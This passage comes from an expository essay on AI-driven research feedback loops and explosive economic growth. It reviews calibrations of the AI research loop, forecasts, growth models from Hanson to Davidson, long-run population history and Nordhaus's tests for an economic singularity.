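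This result is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, and the tenfold estimate mentioned earlier is higher still. The figures below are not in the paper. They come from putting those growth rates into its formula, on these assumptions:

- Research effort still triples each year, so faster algorithmic progress means a higher return to research.
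- The elasticity of capability stays at 6.5.
- Growth has been steady enough for the ratio of the two growth rates to equal the return.
- Research effort rose fourfold, or in the last column twofold, over the same 16 points.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Loop strength if research effort rose fourfold | Loop strength if it rose twofold |
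|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The fourfold gain falls just short of the threshold with sixfold growth and exceeds it with tenfold growth. However, staff reported a gain in their own output, and research effort also includes compute. With Greenblatt's weights, a fourfold gain in output multiplies research effort by only about 2.1, so the last column is more realistic. Even Cotra's tenfold gain would multiply research effort by only about 3.2 if labour and compute mattered equally.

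The inputs are also inconsistent with each other. At an elasticity of 6.5, gaining 16 points takes about a twelvefold rise in the product of training compute and efficiency. If efficiency tripled and compute quadrupled each year, that would take one year, but the two Claude models came out more than a year apart. At least one of the three figures must be too high for this period. Compute growth is a good candidate, given what Kaplan wrote. The elasticity is another, because newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute, so a simple comparison between models can overstate the effect of compute.

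An average over 16 points can also fail to show a recent change. If the first 12 points doubled research effort and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9% per point, but the last four points would have added 17% each, which is above even the highest threshold in the table. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising, so the feedback could pass the threshold before the average does.

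Their paper provides what is needed for a second check that does not rely on surveys. Older estimates of how far running a model for longer makes up for lower ability imply that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30% more AI agents. If companies spend their money well, a 1% increase in agents increases research by 1% multiplied by the agents' share of research spending. Even at 30% per point, agents would have to account for more than about half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold, or more than about a third to reach the 9% threshold. No company has published the share it spends on agents.

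In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine economists called the calibration "very loose". The calibration makes a self-sustaining acceleration look unlikely during 2025 and early 2026, but does not rule one out in late 2026.

### Sceptics and forecasters

Some people doubt that these measurements point towards an intelligence explosion. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that one is not imminent. That month, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained why Anthropic's chart of AI-led research did not persuade him that one was close.

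Narayanan distinguishes steps that people often conflate. A company can delegate tasks to AI without fully automating them, and automate every task without automating the whole process. Even automating the whole process does not necessarily speed up progress. He points to software companies where AI already writes almost all the code, but which still need programmers and release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefit to users. He expects the same in research, where people will still do the work between tasks because nobody can specify that work well enough to delegate it.

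He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas.

METR's November results are the best evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could suggest a single step up at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. He considers that reading untenable once recent internal models are included, which raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

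This only partly answers Narayanan, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the ones he expects AI to take over. A doubling on those tasks is compatible with slower progress on everything else and with Naam's conclusion that no explosion is imminent.

Public models are getting harder to use as evidence either way. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR had already had this problem with Mythos Preview, which could work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

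Forecasters mostly expected less acceleration. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. About 15 months later, METR used a different measure and estimated that the pace of progress at one company had doubled. The threefold increase has not clearly happened, but it now looks more likely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Jack Clark went much further in May, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will be able to build its own successor without help.

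### What companies could publish

Companies have begun to release some of the missing data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company uses its compute. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's history of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training shapes its behaviour. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's history of the same measure.

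Loss is useful because researchers can use it to predict much of a finished model's strength. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Researchers also can't use a chart of loss over time to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs unless the company says how much compute each model used.

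Several items on the wish list of Cunningham and colleagues would fill in their formula directly:

- Training compute for models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithmic efficiency grows.
- Research spending on staff, data, experiments and AI agents, which would show how fast research effort grows and how much the agents contribute.
- The share of technical advances that AI finds, and how well AI does alone on real training problems.
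- A randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to research.

In the trial, a company could randomly give some teams a model five ECI points behind the newest one, with the same compute for every team. The teams with the newest model should make about 2.2 times as much progress as the others at the 15% threshold, and about 1.5 times as much at the 9% estimated from the staff survey. The trial would address the factor that nobody has measured. It might also avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because researchers who refuse to work without AI may still agree to use an older model for a few months.

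## Growth models in which the economy explodes

METR and Anthropic measure a research loop that runs inside a company, but another loop runs through the whole economy. Better AI produces more goods and services, companies spend part of the extra income on chips and research, and that spending produces better AI. If the research loop is slightly too weak to keep accelerating by itself, the extra money could be enough to sustain the acceleration.

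Economists describe an economy like this with three equations. The first gives output, for example

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

where *A* is technology, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and chips) and *L* is labour. In competitive markets, the exponents are also the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. The second equation adds savings to the stock of capital and subtracts wear. The third is the ideas equation, which turns research into better technology.

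In this economy, doubling capital raises output by only 32%. Because of these diminishing returns, growth stops unless technology or the workforce grows. If machines could do all the work, doubling the machines would double output, which would pay for twice as many new machines. AI matters so much in these models because it would let people add labour by buying machines.

### Hanson's machine workers

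Robin Hanson worked out such a model ten years before he debated Yudkowsky. His *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) reported that growth rates "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more". The full version followed in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001).

Hanson distinguishes ordinary computers, which make workers more productive, from machines intelligent enough to replace workers. Both get cheaper at the same rate. At first a machine worker costs more than its work is worth, so nobody builds one, and cheaper computers raise human wages. Once the price falls far enough, companies build machine workers until human wages match the cost of using a machine. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices do. People could still grow rich if they owned a steady share of the capital.

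The growth rate of output in this model is

(*t* + *l* × *p* + *c* × *d*) / (1 − *k* − *c*)

where *t* is the growth rate of general technology, *p* is that of the human population, and *d* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The exponents on labour, other capital and computers are *l*, *k* and *c*. When machines replace workers, labour's exponent moves from *l* to *c*. Hanson assumed that technology grows 1% a year and population 1.5%, that *k* is 0.5, and that computer prices halve every two years.

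| | Before machines replace workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on human labour | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exponent on computers | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Top of the fraction | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth of output per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

The numerator rises fivefold because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The denominator halves because output can now buy more of the inputs needed to produce further output.

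This is a lasting change in the growth rate, from one exponential to a much faster one, and its size depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If prices halved only every four years, the same formula would give growth of 25% a year. Growth would also be slower if customers insisted on human service for some jobs. If people kept a fifth of labour's original exponent, output would double every 27 months.

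The switch can also be gradual. In a second version, Hanson ranked all jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Suppose this advantage is three times as large at the 75th-percentile job as at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years, if output per person grew by an average of 22% a year over those years.

In all these cases, Hanson assumed that technology improves at a fixed pace, whatever the economy does. He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience, choosing values that reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. If machines take over 3.6% of labour's role, the doubling time drops to 13 months. At 4%, steady growth is impossible and the growth rate keeps rising. Hanson set this version aside to keep his estimates conservative, but later economists have mostly studied models with this kind of feedback.

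### Automating goods and automating ideas

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones (who modelled research as a set of tasks) and Charles Jones (of the ideas equation), focuses on the feedback. It distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. "Type I" is superexponential growth in which output stays finite at every date, and "Type II" is singular growth, in which output becomes infinite by a fixed date. They read Kurzweil as predicting Type I and Vinge as predicting Type II.

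A Type I explosion can happen if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving at a steady pace. Output is then *A* × *K*, and its growth rate is

*g* + *s* × *A* − *δ*

where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *s* the share of output that people save and *δ* the share of capital that wears out each year. Here is an invented example in which *g* is 2%, *s* is 20% and *δ* is 5%.

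| Year | Yearly output per unit of capital (*A*) | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 35 | 0.6 | 9% |
| 70 | 1.2 | 21% |
| 105 | 2.4 | 45% |

Each improvement in technology makes every machine better at producing more machines, so the growth rate rises. But the process takes a century here, because nothing speeds up the research.

A Type II explosion needs faster research. Suppose that machines do all of it, while people still make the goods:

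d*A*/d*t* = *K* × *A*^(1 − β)

Better technology raises output, output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. Technology and income become infinite in finite time if β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is below one. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 for the American economy, and at that value the growth rate falls. Aghion and colleagues point out that AI might avoid one reason ideas get harder to find, which is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. But if the reason is that the easy discoveries have already been made, better researchers won't change what is left to discover.

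Growth can also explode when machines do only part of the work. Let *a* be the share of tasks in making goods that machines do, and *b* the share of research tasks. If a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, the condition for a Type II explosion is

*b* / ((1 − *a*) × β) > 1

The term 1 − *a* appears because extra output is invested in machines that produce still more output, and this multiplier grows as *a* rises. If machines do half of each kind of work and β is 0.5, the left side is 2, so growth explodes. If β is 3.1, the left side is 0.32, and machines would have to do more than 76% of each kind of work for growth to explode.

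This condition applies only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks people still perform limit total output, and growth explodes only if machines take over all of them. Partial automation could still raise growth. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth settles at a steady rate, even as the automated share approaches 100%. Workers concentrate in fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of people per task grows exponentially even though the workforce doesn't.

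They also consider the futurists' version, in which an AI keeps improving itself until its intelligence becomes infinite. Output does not automatically become infinite too, because production takes physical work as well as thought. Output also explodes if the superintelligence can improve physical technology without limit. If physical technology has a maximum, output can stay finite even when intelligence is infinite.

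Another of their objections is that faster invention could weaken the incentive to fund research. A company invests in research because it expects to profit from an invention until a better one replaces it. If AI made inventions follow one another almost instantly, each would earn profits for almost no time. In a model where machines do the first step of each invention and people have to do the second, this discourages companies from paying for the human step, and faster machines can end up slowing growth. The objection applies to research funded for profit, but a government that funds research for its public benefit would not stop just because the inventor's profits were short-lived.

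### Machines that copy themselves and machines that improve themselves

People often confuse two abilities that machines can have in these models. Machines can make more machines like themselves if they can do all the work of production, and they can make better machines if they can do research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), compares the effects of these two abilities.

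They conclude that copying raises growth more reliably. If machines can fully replace workers in production, output grows exponentially, and probably fast, even if technology stops improving. The growth rate is determined by how many machines each machine can build in a year. As long as somebody could build such machines at some price, rising wages would eventually make them profitable, even if that price never fell.

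Land and natural resources could slow this down, since nobody can copy them. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, so machines could replace nearly everything else. At 5%, output grows 1/0.05, or 20, times as fast as technology, compared with about 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. If technology improves 1% a year, growth is exponential again, but at 20% a year instead of 1.5%.

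Automating research has less certain effects if people still do the rest of the work. Bloom and colleagues found a return to research of about a third. At that return, automating all research would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the return exceeds one, full automation of research makes output infinite by a fixed date.

Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why machines might get a higher return than people do. Computers can combine into one large, closely connected system, whereas human researchers can only talk to one another. A laboratory can also run many copies of its best researcher. As human research grew, it had to draw on less talented people, and one estimate that corrects for this puts the return at about 0.6, still below one. However, if some knowledge comes only from doing things in the real economy, even a vast number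 of copies of Einstein would eventually run short of new information.

| Work that machines take over | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| Production, no fixed resources, technology improving | Growth rate rises exponentially |
| Production, with resources at 5% of income | About 13 times as fast, then steady |
| Research only, return of one third | Half as fast again |
| Research only, return above one | Infinite output by a fixed date |
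| Production and research | Infinite output by a fixed date, for almost any return |

Automating both production and research does far more for growth than automating either alone. If resources earn 5% of income and β is 3.1, growth explodes when machines have taken over production and do only about 16% of research. The order in which AI acquires these abilities also matters, because automated research may do little for growth by itself but could bring forward the robots that automate production.

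Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect something closer to Hanson's result. They think that once machines can do all the essential work, growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which has historically been 20 to 30% a year. They regard infinite output as physically impossible, but their forecast stays moderate mainly because they assume that chips will keep improving at the old rate. That rate would rise if AI sped up chip research.

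### When the loops add up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines software, chips, general research and the production of goods in one model. In the model, progress in one field makes research in the others more productive, and growing output pays for more research. Growth explodes in this model if the share of work that AI does in each sector, divided by how quickly that sector's returns diminish, sums to more than one across the sectors.

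A simplified version, with a fixed human workforce and a supply of AI labour that grows at a rate *g*, shows where the condition comes from.

1. AI labour equals the quality of software, times the quality of chips, times the amount spent on chips. Its growth rate *g* is therefore the sum of the growth rates of these three.
2. If AI does a share *f* of the research in some field, technology there tends towards a growth rate of (*f*/β) × *g*.
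3. Spending on chips grows as fast as output. Output grows because AI does part of the work of making goods, and because general technology improves. Saving multiplies the second effect by one over the labour share.
4. Adding everything up gives the growth in AI labour that a growth rate of *g* brings about. If the total is larger than *g*, growth accelerates.

Davidson and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, and a labour share near 0.6. Growth then explodes if

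*f*(software) + *f*(hardware)/0.2 + *f*(general research)/(3.1 × 0.6) + *f*(goods) > 1

Because the divisor for hardware is so small, automating 1% of chip research counts five times as much as automating 1% of software research. Automating 1% of general research counts about half as much as automating 1% of software research.

| Where AI does a share *f* of the work | Total | Share needed for an explosion |
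|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.5 × *f* | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 × *f* | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 × *f* | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 × *f* | Just over 100% |

If AI did all software research and nothing else, the total would be exactly one, and growth would be exponential. Any contribution from another sector would raise the total above one and make growth faster than exponential.

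The world may be further from the 13% threshold than it sounds, because the share counts only work that AI does entirely by itself, weighted by its importance, and covers factories and chip laboratories as well as offices. It isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research, where people still supervised the work. Crossing the threshold also wouldn't necessarily make growth accelerate quickly. At 14% everywhere, the total would be 1.06, and an acceleration that weak could take a very long time to become visible.

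### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, to see how fast an explosion might be. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector, which leads to a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years.

Putting these shares into the condition gives a total of 1.33. Software contributes 1, hardware 0.25, goods 0.05 and general research 0.03. Money flowing back from a richer economy adds only 0.08, and most of the excess over the threshold comes from the small share of chip research that AI does.

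The six-year figure depends on strong assumptions. AI has to do all software research, which it does not yet do at any company. The equations must also have no ceiling on the quality of software or chips and no minimum generation time, because either would keep the curve from reaching infinity. The last and steepest part of the curve is therefore the least believable. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks between tasks do not overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

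The hardware estimate, which comes from Moore's law, is the most doubtful. The efficiency of chips doubled about every 18 months while the number of people working on them grew only a fifth as fast, which suggests a return of 5 and a β of 0.2. As Trammell and Korinek point out, this assumes that the chip industry did not benefit from research elsewhere. If half of its progress came from better materials, lasers and software that others developed, the return is only 2.5 and β is 0.4.

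The following table shows the results for other values. The last two columns give the total for the six-year scenario with the return to software research at 1 and then at 0.8, the figure Erdil and colleagues found for chess programs.

| β for hardware | Share needed everywhere | Share needed in software and hardware | Total, software return of 1 | Total, software return of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
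| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| 3.1 | 35% | 76% | 1.09 | 0.89 |

A software return of 1 brings the total to the threshold, so any positive return for hardware pushes the scenario past it. If the software return is slightly lower, the outcome depends on hardware. Existing estimates for software range from well below 1 to well above it, so the case for an explosion relies on a hardware estimate calculated as if the chip industry had improved in isolation.

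### Two simulations of the transition

The explosion condition takes the automated shares as given. Two larger models are designed to predict how those shares rise by linking AI capabilities to the amount of effective compute.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used a model to forecast the time between AI that can do 20% of human work and AI that can do all of it. His best guess was that crossing this gap takes 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence for these numbers is thin, and includes comparisons of GPT-2 with GPT-3 and of brain size with intelligence in people.

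The model then simulates how quickly the world covers that distance. Once AI can do about 6% of cognitive work, investors notice its potential, and spending on chips and research speeds up. Each further task that AI takes over makes output and research grow faster. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. A large supply of AI labour for its own half could then multiply output by up to four, for a total gain of between two and eight times.

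With only human researchers and the bottlenecks that Davidson included, the transition takes about 12 years. If AI helps with the research, it takes about five. Allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs lowers the median to about three years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is lower partly because AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

The supply of factories and equipment limits how much AI labour can raise output. Davidson made what he called a "wild guess" that unlimited AI labour, with no additional capital, would raise world output only about sixfold but would speed up hardware research a hundredfold. An explosion in technology could therefore be well under way before it was obvious in national income figures.

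Some of the model's inputs are out of date. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, a deliberately cautious figure. For language models, it has doubled roughly every nine months. He wrote that faster software progress would bring human-level AI forward by two to five years and shorten the transition. The model also leaves out data and the delay between developing an AI system and deploying it. Including these would lengthen the transition.

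Epoch AI's *GATE* has a similar core, but Davidson set the growth of spending by hand, while *GATE* derives it from the choices of an imaginary planner. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, AI research and other capital, aiming to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Higher output makes investment less of a sacrifice, and the prospect of automation makes it more rewarding. Building up chips or factories quickly costs extra, so the planner spreads investment over time.

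The planner is also the model's most questionable feature. In the basic version, it knows exactly how much compute will automate which share of work, and it takes into account the benefits of research to everyone. Real investors know far less and keep only part of the gains, so they would probably invest later and more cautiously. To address these problems, Epoch AI offers one optional setting in which investors learn about AI's potential over time and another in which they undervalue research. Even with these settings, the planner has no rivals whose inventions could wipe out its profits, so *GATE* cannot test Aghion and colleagues' objection about incentives.

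Users of *GATE* can also choose whether the people whose work AI takes over all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce for good. In the first case, automation frees labour for work that AI can't yet do, as it does in Davidson's model. In the second, the economy loses that labour, and the remaining human tasks hold output back more. Epoch AI chose these extremes to keep the model simple, and the real outcome would probably lie between them.

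## What long-run economic history shows

In the growth models above, output pays for machines, the machines produce new ideas, and the ideas raise output. For most of history, the ideas came from people. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth in world population and output accelerated while this older loop lasted, and some economists take this as a reason to expect another acceleration. But the loop ended more than a century ago, and the richest countries have grown at a steady rate since then.

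### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a simple version of the loop on two assumptions:

- Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use what others invent. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast.
- Population is always as large as technology can feed. When farming improves, population grows until income per person has fallen back to its old level.

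The first assumption makes the growth rate of technology proportional to population, and the second makes the growth rate of population proportional to that of technology. Together they give

d*p*/d*t* = *c* × *p*²

where *p* is population and *c* is a constant. This is the feedback equation with *r* = 2, so population heads for infinity on a definite date.

Growth can accelerate in Kremer's model even if ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder too quickly. The limit depends on land, because a larger population has less land per person. Kremer's equations imply that growth accelerates if β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is below one divided by land's share of income. Kremer considered one third a generous estimate of that share, which puts the limit on β at 3.

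The table uses Kremer's population figures. The last column is the growth rate divided by population, which would be constant if the model were exactly right.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.11% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07% | 0.99% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.28% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.07% |
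| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.06% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.07% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.04% |

The model fits the data well from the year 1000 to 1960, except during the Mongol invasions, the Black Death and the wars of the early 17th century, when growth stopped or reversed. The fit is poor for earlier periods. Population rose 24-fold between 4000 BC and AD 1, but its growth rate was slightly lower at the end of that period than at the start.

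Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other, and found that technology and population grew faster in those that started with more people. Ideas now cross borders, and a small country such as Belgium is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere. The model therefore does not predict that populous countries are richer today.

Three decades earlier, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960), had fitted nearly the same equation to 24 population estimates to get their date of 13 November 2026. They chose a Friday the 13th, so they were probably not entirely serious. Population was still above the curve in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and by about 2000 population had fallen below the curve. When the date came, a little over 8 billion people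 were alive.

### A smooth curve or separate eras

Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. He first fitted three of them to estimates of world output in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) and explained the idea to general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008).

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Number of doublings |
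|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Each switch took less time than a single doubling had taken in the era before. Hanson wrote that if another switch followed the pattern, the world economy would soon take between a week and a month to double, though his own ratios give three weeks to three months. In the slower version, modelled on the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign of change.

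Hanson guessed when this might happen by counting doublings. If the industrial era lasts for about as many doublings as the first two eras did, the next switch is already overdue. He also considered an earlier era, in which animal brains grew through 16 doublings, and used it to estimate a date of around 2075, although six more doublings at 15 years each would last until the late 2090s. He thought only something that replaced human labour could cause such a switch, because every other input is too small a part of the economy.

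Two switches are very little to extrapolate from, and they differ by a factor of four. Kremer's own table gives Hanson some support, since growth was roughly steady for the 4,000 years before AD 1. But by 1500, well before factories existed, it had reached 0.25% a year, three times Hanson's rate for the farming era. Some of that was recovery from the Black Death. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population grew exponentially at first and followed a curve like von Foerster's only from about 1700.

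Decades of steady growth are evidence against Kremer's smooth curve, on which growth should already be speeding up. They are not evidence against Hanson's eras, because growth could stay steady until shortly before the switch to the next era.

### Infinity in 2047

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) is the most thorough test of the smooth curve. It uses world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and adds random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can affect all later growth. With these shocks, the timing of the explosion varied widely across 20 simulated histories. One economy exploded before 3000 BC, and others still had not by AD 5000.

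Starting from the economy of 2019, Roodman's fitted model gave a chance of only 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output would never become infinite, though he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Tom Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model also implies a 50% chance that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2043.

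Roodman checked the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than the model allows for. All four data points since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts.

Recent growth is well below the path that Roodman's model projects without random shocks. His projected figures for 2037 and 2046 lie on a curve whose yearly growth rate is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047. The curve gives 8.5% for 2026, when the world economy grew at roughly 3%. The curve passed 3% in about 1987, so growth is now some 40 years behind it.

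Roodman thinks the result shows that an economy that reinvests in technology is unstable and could crash as well as boom. He does not expect infinite output. When his model included natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

### How the loop broke

The ancient figures are very rough. Kremer and Roodman both rely on population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." When growth is slow, small errors in these estimates can greatly change the calculated growth rate. If 2 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, rather than 4 million, the growth rate over the next 5,000 years was four times as high as in the table.

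Output is even harder to estimate. The world income estimates that DeLong (1998) used for his long-run series begin only in 1820. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplied 4 million people by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. This method is reasonable, since most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, but it makes the early output figures mainly population figures in another unit. Roodman's fit therefore doesn't independently support Kremer's. But better data would probably not overturn the basic finding, because growth of even 1% a year could not have lasted long in ancient times. A population of 4 million growing at that rate would pass 8 billion in under 800 years.

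A more serious objection is that the loop no longer exists. In Kremer's model, extra output supports a larger population. But from about 1880, people in the richer countries used the extra output to live better and had fewer children. Kremer expected something like this in a fuller version of his model, where population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes slowly rise, and population growth falls when incomes are high.

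Growth then stopped accelerating where technology was most advanced. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. This is hard to explain with Roodman's model, which contains only output. Theories that count people and ideas separately can explain it, because in them growth accelerates only when extra output produces extra researchers.

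### Machines in place of children

Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop. If AI systems can do the work of people in production and research, extra output can again pay for extra workers, as in the models of the last section. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly suggested in *1960: the year the singularity was cancelled* (2019) that AI could turn money into researchers.

The feedback loop might be stronger with machines than it was with people. Natural resources now receive less than 5% of income, which would raise Kremer's limit on β from 3 to at least 20. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for the American economy is slightly too high for the loop to accelerate under the old limit, but well below the new one. Companies can also add machines faster than parents can raise children.

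Accepting this reply means giving up Roodman's date, however. If growth depends on whether output can buy workers, then a curve fitted to 12,000 years of human births cannot be used to predict when AI will be able to replace them. In a forum discussion of Nordhaus's work, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted that growth might accelerate again but thought the recent slow decades should push Roodman's date back by at least 20 to 40 years. Past growth supports the claim that a closed loop can accelerate for a long time, but only evidence about AI can show whether AI will close the loop.

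### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus searched American data for early signs of accelerating growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which he first circulated as a draft in 2015. He defined a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, which is extremely fast but finite.

In his model, information capital, such as computers and software, improves quickly while the supply of labour stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, capital takes a growing share of income. Growth speeds up because capital helps to produce more capital. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even as workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

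The model suggested six things to look for. These are the results in the 2017 revision by Nordhaus.

| Test | Result | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Unclear: the elasticity is close to one | – |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No: it peaked in the 1950s | – |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes: almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
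| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | No: the ratio has fallen slowly | – |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes | More than 100 years away |
| Does progress missing from the computing figures appear as faster productivity growth elsewhere? | No | – |

The 2015 draft also asked whether capital goods were getting cheaper at an increasing rate and whether wage growth was rising. Neither was.

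Nordhaus got his dates by extending past trends until capital's share reached 80%, the point at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation. The dates depend on capital improving no faster than before. With his elasticity of 1.25, capital's share rises from 40% to 80% when effective capital per worker rises about 7,800-fold. This takes 94 years if effective capital per worker grows 10% a year, but it would take only 13 if it doubled every year. AI chips and software do improve that fast, but they are a small part of all capital, and trucks and buildings improve more slowly.

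In *Failed Singularity Model*, a comment on Nordhaus's paper, Hanson points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The model therefore leaves out AI that speeds up AI research, so the six tests could miss this effect at first.

### The same tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others. It drops the ratio of capital to output because machines that build machines might eventually produce so much that the ratio falls. Nordhaus's negative result on that test may therefore mean little. On 1 July 2026, the 12 indicators stood as follows.

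| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; two measures of productivity growth; energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

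The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two results it labels strong are weaker than that label suggests, because the lab compares each indicator with its trend level in 2010. A share that kept rising as it did before modern AI can therefore count as strong evidence, and the lab says both of these continued their old upward trends.

Capital's share has kept rising since then. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half of American income. If everything else counts as capital's share, as in Nordhaus's rough measure, that share is now 50.4%. At his rate of increase, it would reach 80% in about 2090, which is within his original range, so the record low in workers' share does not bring his date much closer.

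Investment has changed far more abruptly. Wachter and Wachter report that the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double (*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, 2026). They calculate that spending this much makes sense if the companies expect a possible boom to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The companies could be wrong, and output per hour in American business outside farming rose only 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

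## Why slow sectors may hold growth down

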